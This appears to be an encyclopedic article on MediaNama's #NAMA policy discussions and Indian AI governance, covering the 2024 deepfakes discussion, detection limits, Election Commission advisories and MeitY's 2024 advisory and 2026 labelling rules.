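# MediaNama's #NAMA discussions on AI governance in India

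## How the discussions are run, and the first ones to take up AI (2008 to 2023)

MediaNama is an Indian publication that covers technology policy and the business of the internet. The journalist Nikhil Pahwa founded it in 2008 and still edits it. It also holds discussions, called #NAMA, where company staff, lawyers, researchers, campaigners and some officials debate rules that the Indian government has proposed or just issued. One such event in October 2017 included an hour on artificial intelligence. By January 2024, MediaNama had held an entire event on deepfakes (audio, images or video made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not).

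Before MediaNama, Pahwa edited ContentSutra, the Indian sister of the site paidContent. He told Welsh (2015), in *Are you a Western news company looking to expand to India?*, that he wanted MediaNama to be something like The Economist for India's digital ecosystem, and described it as "fairly opinionated". MediaNama reports on government consultations and takes part in them. According to its event report *App Bans and Network Fees 2023* (2023), MediaNama's readers include policy professionals, government officials, Members of Parliament, startup founders and investors.

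Pahwa is a campaigner as well as an editor. His CV, Pahwa (2025), lists the SaveTheInternet.in campaign for net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, and the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group he co-founded and chaired from 2016 to 2018. It also gives his own figure of over 15,000 people reached by MediaNama's events, without a breakdown.

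Most of the rules that matter here come from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, or MeitY. They apply mainly to intermediaries, which in Indian law are services that store or transmit other people's content, such as social networks. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act) protects an intermediary from liability for what its users post if it exercises due diligence. Lawyers call this protection safe harbour. For example, if a user posts a defamatory video, a platform that has met its duties is not liable for it, though the user is. The IT Rules of 2021, which MeitY has amended several times, set out what an intermediary must do to keep safe harbour, so a short amendment can change the legal position of every large platform in India at once.

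### From notice to report

The Delhi discussion of 10 August 2023 on app bans and network fees is documented from the first notice to the final report. It was about telecoms, but its format was much the same as that of the AI events. The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) had asked for comments on three ideas: banning particular messaging apps instead of shutting down the whole internet, requiring such apps to hold a licence, and making them pay telecom companies for network use.

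MediaNama began with a briefing on the subject on 14 July. On 1 August it invited people to apply for the discussion, and on 6 August it issued an agenda and reading list. In a last call on 9 August, MediaNama (2023) announced that it had confirmed over 140 attendees, though turnout may have been lower.

Anyone may apply to attend a #NAMA discussion, but MediaNama chooses who is admitted. The terms are clearest in the notice for MarketsNama, a day-long conference in Delhi on 19 May 2023. MediaNama (2023) called the event invite-only, warned that registering did not guarantee a place, and said it would send confirmation to applicants who fitted the intended audience. Subscribers had guaranteed access and could attend online. Applicants could suggest questions on the form, and the reading list had about a hundred items, many of them MediaNama's own articles.

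The August 2023 discussion had eight speakers. Two came from the firm Ikigai Law, one was an independent lawyer, and the rest came from research, policy and advocacy bodies, including the Internet Society and the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi. Audience members also spoke, and MediaNama quoted some of them by name, including Deepak Maheshwari of the economic think tank ICRIER. Pahwa took part too, arguing that telecom companies' licences give them an exclusivity that no app has.

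The afternoon's discussion produced five articles on separate questions and a recording on YouTube. On 30 August MediaNama released the report, which contained a summary and quotations grouped by theme. MediaNama's announcement, *Event Report* (2023), listed the eight questions the discussion was meant to answer. Two days later, MediaNama journalist Kamya Pandey emailed the report to TRAI as a submission to the consultation, so a comment from the audience in Delhi could reach the regulator about three weeks after it was made.

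Earlier events were simpler. In *#NAMA*, Krishna (2014) announced an open house on Indian-language content, to be held in Bangalore in July 2014, starting at 4:30 pm and ending with cocktails and dinner. In February 2017, MediaNama and the newspaper Mint held an evening discussion on fake news and the regulation of online content. The agenda in the Centre for Internet & Society's *Fake News, Rumors & Online Content Regulation* (2017) lists a ten-minute introduction and a round table of nearly two hours, moderated by Pahwa. Some later discussions were held entirely online, such as one in June 2023 on anti-tobacco warnings on streaming services. Others are hybrid, such as the April 2026 half-day discussion on the IT Rules, for which MediaNama (2026) offered a Zoom link and set aside two slots for open discussion.

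Attribution rules vary by event. The August 2023 report names the people it quotes, though Pandey told TRAI that MediaNama had paraphrased some comments for brevity. Two days of sessions on the governance of non-personal data in August 2020 ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it, according to the event listing by the Internet Democracy Project (2020).

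MediaNama also holds Briefings, shorter calls in which it explains one new law, rule or government paper. It invites subscribers first. People attend to learn what a text contains, whereas they go to the discussions to debate its merits. After calls on influencers and on messaging services in July 2023, MediaNama invited subscribers to one in August on the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (the DPDP Act), India's new privacy law. On 12 March 2024 it held one on a MeitY advisory about AI.

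### Algorithms at #NAMAprivacy, 2017

The #NAMAprivacy conference in Bangalore on 5 October 2017 came six weeks after India's Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right, while the government was preparing a data protection bill. A week beforehand, MediaNama's *Speakers, wait-list for #NAMAprivacy Bangalore on October 5th* (2017) reported over 100 confirmed attendees, with later applicants on a waiting list. The afternoon had hour-long sessions on AI and privacy, the Internet of Things (everyday devices that collect and send data), and consent and the categorisation of data. More than half of each session was for audience participation.

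The announced list had ten speakers and moderators. Elonnai Hickok and Sunil Abraham came from the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), a research and advocacy group, and Beni Chugh came from the IFMR Finance Foundation. Shailesh Kumar of the ride-hailing company Ola and Akash Mahajan of the security firm Appsecco represented business, and Amlan Mohanty of PLR Chambers represented the legal profession. Kiran Jonnalagadda of HasGeek, Sanjay Jain of the iSPIRT Foundation and the consultant Vinayak Hegde came from the technology community. Pahwa was the tenth. Nobody on the list represented the government, whose bill prompted the event.

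In 2017, this audience understood AI as software that scores and sorts people. Deep (2017) reported in *#NAMAprivacy* that Chugh worried about how such systems work in stages, each dependent on the one before, so that a prejudice already in the data grows into discrimination that nobody intended and that is very hard to detect. Her example was lending, where new kinds of data had brought credit to people without a financial history. She asked whether the large amount of information now held on them might shut them out again.

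The speakers then disagreed about where the law should step in. Pranesh Prakash, policy director at CIS, wanted it to focus on fairness in outcomes, meaning what people do with an algorithm's output. He also wanted to bar algorithms that nobody understands from making decisions on credit or in court. Chugh thought regulation had to cover every stage. She thought businesses should never collect some kinds of data, perhaps including caste or genetic data, and that some processing, such as predicting sexual orientation from photographs, has no good enough purpose. She also thought the law should forbid some outcomes even where the bias was unintended and came to light only over time. Still, she expected companies to do most of this through self-regulation.

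Alok Prasanna Kumar of the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a think tank, objected to regulating algorithms. He argued that the law should instead bind the people and institutions that make and use them, above all the government, which could use an algorithm to deny people benefits. He answered those who thought the subject too complex by pointing to medicines, which regulators manage to oversee despite making mistakes. Mahajan was unpersuaded because he had doubts about enforcement.

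Abraham made the most concrete proposal, a discrimination impact assessment modelled on environmental impact assessments. Before launching a system, an operator would have to show it had checked for unequal effects on protected groups, for instance on upper and lower castes. He thought this much easier than predicting a dam's effect on a forest. Deep (2017), the next part of the *#NAMAprivacy* account, recorded Chugh's point that when a lender excludes a variable such as caste, other variables can stand in for it. Surname and neighbourhood are obvious candidates. Abraham answered that one could delete the caste column and hope for the best, or keep it and test whether the results correlate with it.

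His answer is statistically better, but it conflicts with Chugh's wish to stop the collection of caste data at the outset, because a company that never asked about caste cannot run the test. Her suggestion that the government might be the sole custodian of such data could resolve the conflict, but every audit would then depend on the state.

Other contributions moved away from privacy law. Jain proposed starting from harm, arguing that a recommendation system is neither fair nor unfair in itself, but charging women a higher taxi fare is unfair. Srinivas P, head of data security at Infosys, described a Canadian company that had offered car buyers a maintenance service, gathered data on how and where they drove, and used it to raise some customers' insurance premiums. He thought this was a matter for insurance regulators. Mahajan described a phone manufacturer that used machine learning to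 put its update servers where most downloads occurred. An urgent security patch might then arrive late in regions with fewer downloads. In all these examples, the tool did roughly what its owner wanted, and a data protection law based on consent would have addressed few of them.

### Safe harbour and generative AI, 2019 to 2023

PolicyNext, a half-day event in Delhi on 27 June 2019, covered technology policy as a whole, with the growing control of the internet as its theme. By the time of MarketsNama in May 2023, the future of safe harbour was in doubt. According to one headline on that event's reading list, the minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar blamed safe harbour for toxicity on the internet and said he would do away with it if necessary. The first session was about what a second version of the protection should look like.

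Generative AI, which produces text or images on request, entered the discussions at this point. MediaNama's *MarketsNama 2023* (2023) includes coverage of whether safe harbour should depend on what a platform does and whether it should also cover generative AI. Generative AI is an awkward fit because safe harbour is meant for content that belongs to somebody else, whereas a chatbot's answer comes from the company's own system, though only because a user asked for it. The speakers of 2017 had discussed decisions that software makes about people, but the issue was now who is responsible for what software produces.

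### Who pays

MediaNama earns its money from subscriptions, advertising and event sponsorship, and Pahwa told Welsh that he had always run it for profit rather than scale. Much of the sponsorship comes from companies that the rules under discussion would govern. Facebook, Google and Microsoft supported a first #NAMAprivacy conference in Delhi in September 2017, according to the Centre for Internet & Society (2017). MediaNama (2017) named Google, Amazon, Mozilla, the Internet Society, E2E Networks and Info Edge as supporters of the Bangalore event a month later. Mozilla's *PolicyNext 2019* (2019) lists as supporters the Internet Society's Asia-Pacific arm, Google, Amazon, the hotel company OYO, Facebook and the non-profit Digital Empowerment Foundation. Google and Meta supported both the August 2023 discussion and the January 2024 one on deepfakes.

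Companies sometimes fund MediaNama's discussions of policies that directly concern them. IT for Change's *#NAMApolicy discussion on the National E-commerce Policy* lists Amazon as the supporter of a discussion in Bangalore on the draft national e-commerce policy. Facebook, Google and the payments company PhonePe were among the backers of a discussion on the draft data protection law, according to IT for Change's *#NAMAprivacy discussion on the Data Protection report*.

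MediaNama responds to the concern by naming its supporters, marking event notices as advertisements and referring readers of those notices to a Native Advertising policy. Pahwa has long criticised Indian publications that run sponsored content without disclosing it, and in Newslaundry's *TMR Chutki* (2022) he spoke about keeping media funding clean while advertisers influence editorial decisions. But MediaNama does not state in the notices or the August 2023 report how much supporters contributed, or promise that they have no say over topics or speakers.

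The speaker lists offer some indirect evidence of sponsors' influence. The Centre for Internet & Society's *MediaNama* (2017) lists eleven speakers announced for Delhi in September 2017, none of them from Facebook, Google or Microsoft. None of the ten announced for Bangalore worked for a sponsor, and neither did any of the eight in August 2023, although Meta had people in the audience. Non-profit and academic partners did get places on the panels. At an undated #NAMA meeting on payments, however, two Mastercard executives were speakers, and the next session covered the "unintended consequences of regulating fees", according to the agenda in MediaNama's *NAMA community meet in Delhi*. That topic suited a card network well, though having speakers there doesn't show that Mastercard paid for the event. Topics at other meetings mostly follow the government's schedule of drafts and consultations,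 which leaves sponsors less to choose.

The August 2023 discussion is the hardest case. The discussants collectively opposed making messaging apps pay network fees, which would have applied to Meta's WhatsApp, and the speakers included no telecom operator to defend the fees. MediaNama also opposed them in its own name. *Submission for TRAI consultation on Regulatory Mechanism for Over-The-Top (OTT) Communication Services* (Pahwa, 2023) urged TRAI to reject the principle of such fees. Sponsorship does not explain that opinion, because Pahwa had fought for net neutrality since 2015, in a campaign whose main target was Facebook's Free Basics programme. Google and Meta seem more likely to have chosen a forum whose views on this question already suited them than to have bought those views. Still, the panel was lopsided, and TRAI received its conclusions as the record of a discussion, with the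 two sponsors' names on the second page.

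## The January 2024 discussion on deepfakes and its report

On 17 January 2024, three months before voting began in India's general election, MediaNama held a discussion called "Deep Fakes and Democracy", again with support from Meta and Google. It then published a report drawing on the discussion. The fullest outside account of both is *Deepfakes are a threat to India's democracy but also video KYC*, from Biometric Update, a trade publication on identity technology. Pahwa posted his own notes, *Deepfakes and elections* (2024), three days after the event.

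The speakers included Rakesh Maheshwari, a former senior director at MeitY; Saikat Datta, chief executive and co-founder of the policy advisory firm Deepstrat; Tarunima Prabhakar, co-founder of Tattle Civic Technologies; Gautham Koorma, a researcher at UC Berkeley's School of Information; and Shivam Shankar Singh, who has worked on Indian election campaigns. Koorma works on machine learning for audio, according to the notice for a later talk, Hasgeek's *Detecting Deepfakes* (2024). Biometric Update quotes only Koorma, and Pahwa's notes cover only Koorma and Singh, so neither account records what Maheshwari, Datta or Prabhakar argued. The absence of Maheshwari's remarks is a particular loss because he is a former official.

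### What Koorma and Singh argued

Koorma said that a deepfake becomes much harder to detect once somebody posts it on social media, because platforms convert uploads to their own format and compress them. Pahwa concluded that the government should not hold safe harbour "to ransom", since no platform can find every deepfake. Two weeks before the event, he had written in *The real problem with AI fakery* (2024) that no platform could survive liability for imperfect detection, and had proposed that platforms remove deepfakes on a "best efforts" basis. Koorma's point is a good reason not to punish a platform for every fake it misses, but it has less force against a duty to act on complaints, which a platform can read without a detector.

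Singh was more interested in the people who make the fakes. He said that the Election Commission of India, which runs national and state elections, had filed few cases against politicians for disinformation, and that even those were dropped or withdrawn. He also said that parties flood the Commission with complaints it struggles to handle. Pahwa added that passing the problem to platforms is easier for everyone else, and that regulation seemed to be heading towards penalising platforms but not the perpetrators.

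The Election Commission of India's figures only partly support Singh's point about its capacity. During the 2024 campaign, the Commission counted about 425 major complaints, on all subjects, from parties and candidates, and had acted on or disposed of 400. The pending ones included complaints by the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) and the opposition Congress about divisive statements by each other's leading campaigners. A shortage of staff doesn't explain why those in particular were still pending.

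### Why detection falls short

According to MediaNama's report, detection has limited success partly because forgers' tools improve with each generation. A detector is a model trained on real and fake examples to recognise the traces that generators leave. A new generator leaves different traces, and the detector's developers can collect examples only once people are using it. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that two open-source video detectors were on average 21.3% less accurate on clips that appeared to come from diffusion models, the newer technique behind tools such as OpenAI's Sora. Retraining on recent examples cut the gap to 5.4%, but developers have to retrain their detectors each time the technique changes.

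The report also warned that bad actors can remove watermarks, the marks that a generator adds to identify its output. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that content is not AI-generated. Anyone can crop out a visible label, and a screenshot doesn't keep a label stored in the file's metadata. A signal hidden in the pixels or sound is harder to remove, but compression and added noise can weaken it. People who run an open-source generator on their own computers can often turn watermarking off.

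The report's best-known figure is the 90% accuracy that audio detection algorithms reach in the laboratory. They do worse on clips circulating on social media, because compression removes faint detail that listeners won't miss but a detector may depend on. Koorma also discussed a second method, in which a platform checks a clip against a database of known fakes by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from each file. With an ordinary hash, the smallest change to the file produces a completely different code. Some hashes tolerate small changes, but a forger can keep cropping the clip or altering the sound until the match fails.

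The 90% figure is out of date, and better measurements exist. Chandra and colleagues collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024. They scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. Three open-source audio detectors that had scored 0.99 or more on their original test data scored between 0.43 and 0.58 on this collection. Commercial products did much better, and the best reached 89% accuracy on audio, 82% on images and 78% on video. The 89% for audio is probably too high, because the team used commercial detectors to help label some of the clips.

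Even the retrained audio detectors had weaknesses that matter in India. Background music lowered their accuracy by about 18%, and they were about 7% less accurate on languages other than English. Shaikh (2025), in *Inside India's Attempt to Tame Deepfakes*, still found detection tools inconsistent across languages. As of July 2026, detectors also still performed worse in real use than in the laboratory. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites one benchmark on which simple changes to quality defeat most open-source detectors. On another benchmark it cites, made up of images that fool people, the leading detectors do little better than chance.

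Even 90% accuracy would be too low for automatic scanning, because genuine clips vastly outnumber fakes. Suppose a platform checks 1,000,000 clips, of which 1% are fake, with a detector that is right 90% of the time on both kinds. It would flag 9,000 of the 10,000 fakes and 99,000 of the 990,000 genuine clips, so about 8% of the flagged clips would be fake. With 99% accuracy, half of the flagged clips would be fake.

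The same detector is far more useful to fact-checkers. If people send them 1,000 suspicious clips and half are fake, the detector flags 450 fakes and 50 genuine clips, so nine out of ten flags are correct. India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which described its work for the World Economic Forum (2024), gets its clips through a public tipline, so somebody already doubts them.

### Video identity checks

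The report's other warning was about fraud in video KYC. KYC ("know your customer") is the identity check a bank makes before opening an account. In the video version, the customer joins a call and shows an identity document, and the bank compares the face with the document. A fraudster who has someone else's photograph and details can replace the camera's picture with a live face swap. The face then matches the document, and the fraudster can still nod and answer questions. Biometric Update describes these checks as critical for UPI, India's instant payment system.

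Koorma recommended biometrics as a defence, but expected people to break them and said the technology would "continuously need to evolve". According to Biometric Update, the report doesn't explicitly mention liveness detection, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. The omission is odd because face recognition alone would accept a good enough forgery of the right face.

Researchers have done little work on real-time deepfakes since. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, classified 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025 and found none whose main subject was real-time or live-stream fakes. Yet in 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake.

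### The recommendations

By Biometric Update's account, MediaNama said there was no simple solution and made these recommendations:

- AI companies should make content created with their services detectable, restrict the creation of some kinds of content, and change their terms of use so that they don't earn money from disinformation spread through deepfakes.
- Social media platforms should take deepfakes down or limit their spread by shadow-banning, which means showing a post to fewer people without telling its author.
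- The Election Commission could ban political parties from using deepfakes at all during the coming general election.
- Funders should put more money into detection, and there should be more work on media literacy. Biometric Update names no particular body for either.

MediaNama also suggested mandatory digital fingerprinting, though the account doesn't specify who would impose the requirement or who would have to comply. Biometric Update presents all of these as the report's conclusions and attributes none of them to a speaker. Koorma's and Singh's recorded remarks support the general diagnosis, but neither is on record as asking for the ban.

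Shadow-banning is hard to reconcile with the report's own doubts about detection. If a platform used the detector in the illustration above, it would suppress 99,000 genuine clips, and their creators, unaware of this, would have no reason to appeal. Taking clips down with notice is harsher, but mistakes are easier to correct. The duties for AI companies are also limited, because they constrain only the firms that comply, and a forger can use an open-source model instead.

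### Banning parties from using deepfakes

The proposed ban is attractive in practice because political parties are identifiable and already answer to the Commission, and a complete prohibition would spare officials from judging the intent behind each clip. Pahwa himself had raised that difficulty on 3 January, when he asked what would happen if a deepfake was satire or part of a fact-check. A ban limited to parties would also leave comedians and ordinary citizens free to mock politicians.

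But parties have legitimate uses for the same technology, and whether the ban would cover those uses depends on what counts as a deepfake. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 37 people in India in June 2024, including political consultants, influencers and fact-checkers. They sorted AI portrayals of politicians by whether the AI was obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal was flattering or hostile. Supporters put Prime Minister Narendra Modi onto footage of a dancing rapper, which was flattering and obviously artificial. Campaign teams had candidates' speeches dubbed into other languages with the candidates' permission, which was flattering and often hard to notice. Somebody swapped the faces of two opposition leaders into a Bollywood scene in which the characters bemoan their failures. Daepp and colleagues reserve the word "deepfake" for portrayals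 that are both hostile and hidden, such as a speech altered to include something the politician never said.

Under a broad definition, a party could not use AI to translate its own leader's speech, even though campaigns in India work across 22 languages (DiResta, 2026, *Democracy vs Deepfakes*). The narrow one would allow this, but the Commission would again have to judge clips one at a time. Asking only whether the person shown gave consent doesn't work either, because a candidate can consent to a clip meant to deceive. Index on Censorship reports that the AI entrepreneur Divyendra Singh Jadoun refused requests from some campaign teams for poor-quality fakes of their own candidate, which they wanted so that they could later dismiss damaging genuine footage as fake.

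Whether satire is tolerated also depends on who enforces the rule. In May 2024 Modi called an AI video of himself dancing a "delight". Waghre (2026) recounts in *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India* that when a similar video showed Mamata Banerjee, then chief minister of West Bengal, the police in Kolkata threatened people who shared it. The limits on such videos were still unsettled in September 2026, months after MeitY's labelling duties took effect, when an AI video of Kerala's chief minister dancing drew millions of views. Open Magazine's *Keralam chief minister VD Satheesan Never Danced* (2026) pointed out that India still had no single law on cloning a person's face, voice and movements without permission.

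A narrower rule would have served better than the complete ban. It would bar parties from presenting invented words or conduct as genuine, whoever the subject is, and require them to label other realistic AI content. Campaigners were already asking for something close to the first requirement. According to Waghre, 15 organisations and over 200 individuals urged parties in February 2024 to promise publicly not to make deceptive or manipulative synthetic media. No party made that promise. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the European Union's rule, which relies on disclosure, makes an exception for evidently artistic or satirical content.

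### What the Election Commission did

After holding its own expert discussion on 7 March, the digital rights group SFLC.in also joined others in asking the Commission to intervene urgently, in *Joint letter to ECI on generative AI and manipulated media content* (2024). Waghre traces the Commission's first advisory to a petition in the Delhi High Court, whose judges asked the Commission to consider the petitioners' concerns.

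That advisory came on 6 May, more than two weeks after voting began. By then, Deccan Herald reported, deepfakes of the home minister Amit Shah, the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi and two film actors had led to criminal complaints. The Election Commission of India's *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms* (2024) told parties not to publish or circulate deepfake audio and video. They had to remove any they found within three hours of learning of it and warn the person responsible within the party.

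As written, this came close to MediaNama's ban. However, the press note also warned specifically against deepfakes that "distort information or propagate misinformation", which left it unclear whether an honest dubbed speech was allowed. Waghre adds that the Commission never defined how a party would be notified, and therefore when the three hours began. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the advisory had no statutory force.

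The clearest test came that November, on the eve of the final phase of voting in the state of Maharashtra. The BJP's official account posted what it said were leaked recordings implicating a rival politician and others in a scam. Analyses by two fact-checking organisations suggested that at least three of the clips were AI-generated. Waghre found no public evidence that the Commission acted, and the posts were still up in January 2026. MediaNama's proposed ban would have covered the clips if it had extended to state elections, because they appeared on a party's own account. However, the existing advisory already covered them and made no visible difference.

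The Commission has since moved towards disclosure. In January 2025 it told parties to label synthetic campaign material. In October 2025 it required labels to cover at least 10% of the visible area, required parties to name the creator and keep records, and prohibited using a person's likeness or voice without consent. Business Today's *ECI mandates clear labelling of AI-generated content in political campaigns* (2025) reports that the Commission issued the October rules under its constitutional powers over elections. Waghre found that few, if any, of the AI-made posts he examined from official BJP accounts in 2025 followed the labelling rules. In March 2026 the Commission planned to meet the platforms before a round of state elections, according to CIO Insider's *Election Commission to Discuss Misinformation, Deepfakes* (2026).

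### Deepfakes in the 2024 election

The wave of deceptive deepfakes that many people expected did not arrive. Waghre reports that two Indian fact-checking organisations, AltNews and BoomLive, publicly said synthetic media made up no significant share of the false claims they debunked during the election. Daepp and colleagues' interviewees also saw few deceptive deepfakes compared with other uses of AI. DiResta cites reports of more than 50 million AI-generated voice calls in two months, but some of these were ordinary campaigning. The pattern was similar elsewhere. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* cites a count of just 215 incidents across 50 countries with competitive national elections that year.

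Raza found no documented case anywhere in 2024 of a deepfake video deciding an election. Such a case would be hard to document, because it is difficult to show what changed a result and fact-checkers see little of what circulates in private messages. Still, in Raza's evidence, the main harms are fake intimate images, cloned-voice scams and synthetic-identity fraud. MediaNama's warning about video identity checks is therefore better supported than its warning about the vote.

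Researchers disagree about why Indian parties made so little use of deceptive fakes. Daepp and colleagues emphasise fear of prosecution and of losing reputation. An influencer told them that an arrest had made him more careful about facts, and Jadoun began to watermark his work. But people who agree to be interviewed about their trade have reason to present themselves as careful, and people who post anonymously have less to lose. The Forum on Information and Democracy's *Decryptage Analysis Deepfakes during Elections* (2024) instead emphasises the cost and difficulty of imitating regional accents when the tools worked mainly in English and Hindi. Waghre also thinks that parties lacked the means more than the will. If he is right, the low use of deceptive fakes in 2024 was temporary, and the Maharashtra recordings fit that explanation. AltNews also reported an increase in synthetic media after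 the general election, though it gave no figures.

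## Liability, labelling and safety, from the March 2024 advisory to the 2026 rules

### The AI advisory of March 2024

On 12 March 2024, MediaNama held a Briefing on an AI advisory that MeitY had issued to intermediaries eleven days earlier. The advisory, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), is two pages long. Most of the trouble came from one sentence, which required anyone offering an "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI model to Indian users to get the government's explicit permission and to label the model's output as possibly wrong.

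MeitY also told platforms to ensure that AI on their systems did not let users share unlawful content, "permit any bias or discrimination" or threaten the integrity of elections. It advised platforms whose software could produce deepfakes to attach a label or permanent identifier to the output, so that others could trace the software or the person who used it. It wanted platforms to comply immediately and submit a status report within 15 days.

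The advisory did not define "unreliable". Every chatbot sometimes gives wrong answers, so a cautious company would have had to seek permission for every chatbot it offered. The advisory also required companies to prevent bias, but MeitY did not explain how it would measure it, so each company had to guess what test to use. Sunil Abraham had proposed a test at #NAMAprivacy in 2017, a check before launch for unequal effects on protected groups.

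Lawyers also doubted that MeitY had the power to do this. According to Mondaq's *Analysis MeitY advisory on AI tools and intermediaries*, MeitY often referred to the due diligence duties in the IT Rules but cited no specific provision as the basis for the advisory. The permission requirement was arguably an overreach because it amounted to a licensing system for AI, which the IT Act does not provide for. DataGuidance reports that the minister of state told the press that the advisory was mainly about "significant platforms" and that start-ups should not worry too much. He did not formalise this at the time, and a start-up could hardly have relied on a remark to journalists in court.

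MediaNama's public notice of the Briefing gives its date and subject but none of the discussion. The timing was useful to subscribers, whose status reports were due within days. On 15 March, however, MeitY replaced the advisory and dropped the requirement for government permission. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) presumes that industry concerns prompted the revision. The new version also dropped the status report, according to Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan's *MeitY advisory* (2024). The duty to label unreliable models remained. Companies could complain to MeitY directly in many ways, so a revision three days after the Briefing is no evidence that the Briefing contributed to it.

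### Guidelines instead of a law

MediaNama's next known event on AI was in April 2026, though it may have held others before then. Meanwhile, the government was working on a general AI policy. Khaitan & Co's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) traces the policy to an advisory group that set up a sub-committee on AI governance in 2023. MeitY published the sub-committee's draft in early 2025 and received more than 2,500 submissions. In July it appointed a new committee, with members from government, academia and industry, to finish the text.

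Amlan Mohanty, whom MediaNama had listed as a speaker for #NAMAprivacy in 2017, sat on that drafting committee. India has a fairly small circle of technology lawyers, so some overlap between speakers and committee members is to be expected. His membership doesn't show that anything said in Bangalore influenced the guidelines eight years later.

The committee concluded that existing laws could deal with much of the risk from AI. On liability, it favoured a graded system in which a company's responsibility would depend on what it did, how risky that was and whether it had taken due care. This resembles Alok Prasanna Kumar's argument in 2017 that the law should bind the people and institutions behind an algorithm. But Kumar was most worried about the government's own use of algorithms, which a scheme for sharing liability among companies doesn't address.

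The guidelines, which the government published in November 2025, have no legal force. They rest on seven principles, which the government calls sutras. PIB, the government's press office, lists three bodies to support the guidelines: an AI Governance Group, a Technology & Policy Expert Committee and an AI Safety Institute.

A different committee, under the department for industry and internal trade (DPIIT), handled copyright. Its first working paper, completed in December 2025, proposed that AI companies pay royalties for the works they train on. MediaNama reported on the debate, and its article *DPIIT Royalties Plan Risk Excluding Copyright of Original Creators* describes a discussion that SFLC.in organised at IIIT Hyderabad on 31 January, under the Chatham House Rule. One speaker wondered whether the royalties might come to about two rupees per person.

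That is a serious practical objection, because a model's training data may include work by many millions of people. Even a large fund would pay each of them very little, and finding them could cost more than the payment. The committee had promised a second paper within two months of the first. It had not prepared one by October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

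### The labelling rules of February 2026

MeitY regulated deepfakes through binding rules rather than voluntary guidelines, amending the IT Rules on 10 February 2026 to cover "synthetically generated information". Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026) reproduces the definition, which has two main parts. A computer must have created or altered the audio or video so that it appears real, and it must show a person or event in a way people are likely to find "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event". AI-generated text is outside the definition, though the older rules on unlawful content still apply to it. Routine editing, accessibility improvements and good-faith educational or design work are also exempt.

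Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) sets out the new duties. Intermediaries must label synthetic content and embed provenance information, a record of where the content came from. They must also take active steps to detect and block unlawful material, and handle users' complaints faster. Once a court or competent authority flags unlawful content, they must remove it within three hours, down from 36. This limit applies to all flagged unlawful content, including posts that don't involve AI. An intermediary that fails in these duties can lose safe harbour.

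Some of this resembles what people had asked for at the January 2024 discussion and in the report that followed, which called on AI companies to make their output detectable. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because the European Union and China were bringing in similar labelling requirements around the time of MeitY's draft rules (MediaNews4U, 2025), and MeitY had wanted identifiers on deepfakes since at least March 2024.

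In other respects, the rules depart from what participants wanted. Nikhil Pahwa wanted the rules to require only "best efforts" from platforms, since detectors miss many deepfakes. The duty to detect unlawful fakes still faces that problem, though the three-hour limit largely avoids it because an official has already identified the clip. The new duties fall on intermediaries, so they also don't address Shivam Shankar Singh's complaint that the Election Commission rarely pursued the politicians behind disinformation.

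A satirical video that puts Prime Minister Narendra Modi's face on a dancing rapper would probably need no label, because nobody is likely to mistake it for a real performance. It is less clear whether a campaign speech dubbed in the candidate's cloned voice would need one. It sounds real, but a party could argue that dubbing makes the speech accessible to more voters.

If a messaging app discards a file's provenance information, its users will not know where the clip came from, even if the company that generated it did everything MeitY asked. At an AI summit session on the rules, panellists said social networks and messaging services had been uneven in adopting standards such as C2PA, which attaches a signed history to a file. ThePrint reports that Goel, who defended the rules for the government, was open to market-led solutions but insisted that a user "has the right to know".

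MeitY soon went further in another draft, proposing that a label stay visible for as long as the synthetic image or video is on screen. Unlike a label shown only at the start, this one would remain in a short clip cut from later in the video, though cropping could still remove it. According to StreamingMeme's *India extends synthetic media consultation, tightens labeling rules* (2026), MeitY extended the comment period on its synthetic media proposals to 7 May. The continuous label was still a proposal in July.

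### The discussion of 23 April 2026

MediaNama's April 2026 discussion, at the India Habitat Centre in Delhi, was about a broader set of amendments that MeitY had published on 30 March. Mondaq (2026) reports that MeitY and the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting called them "clarificatory and procedural". The discussion took place during the comment period, which MeitY extended from 14 April to 29 April.

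The two most important changes would make safe harbour depend on following MeitY's advisories, under a new Rule 3(4), and extend the government's powers over online news publishers to ordinary users who post about news and current affairs. Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026) warned that the second change would treat these users like registered publishers and lead them to censor themselves.

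Rule 3(4) is the more important one for AI, as the March 2024 advisory illustrates. When MeitY told companies to seek permission for unreliable models, a company could reasonably reply that the advisory was not binding. Under the draft rule, a company that ignored it could have lost safe harbour. A court might still have found that MeitY had exceeded its powers under the IT Act, but the company would have had to risk its safe harbour to find out. MeitY could also issue the next advisory without the public consultation that preceded the draft rule.

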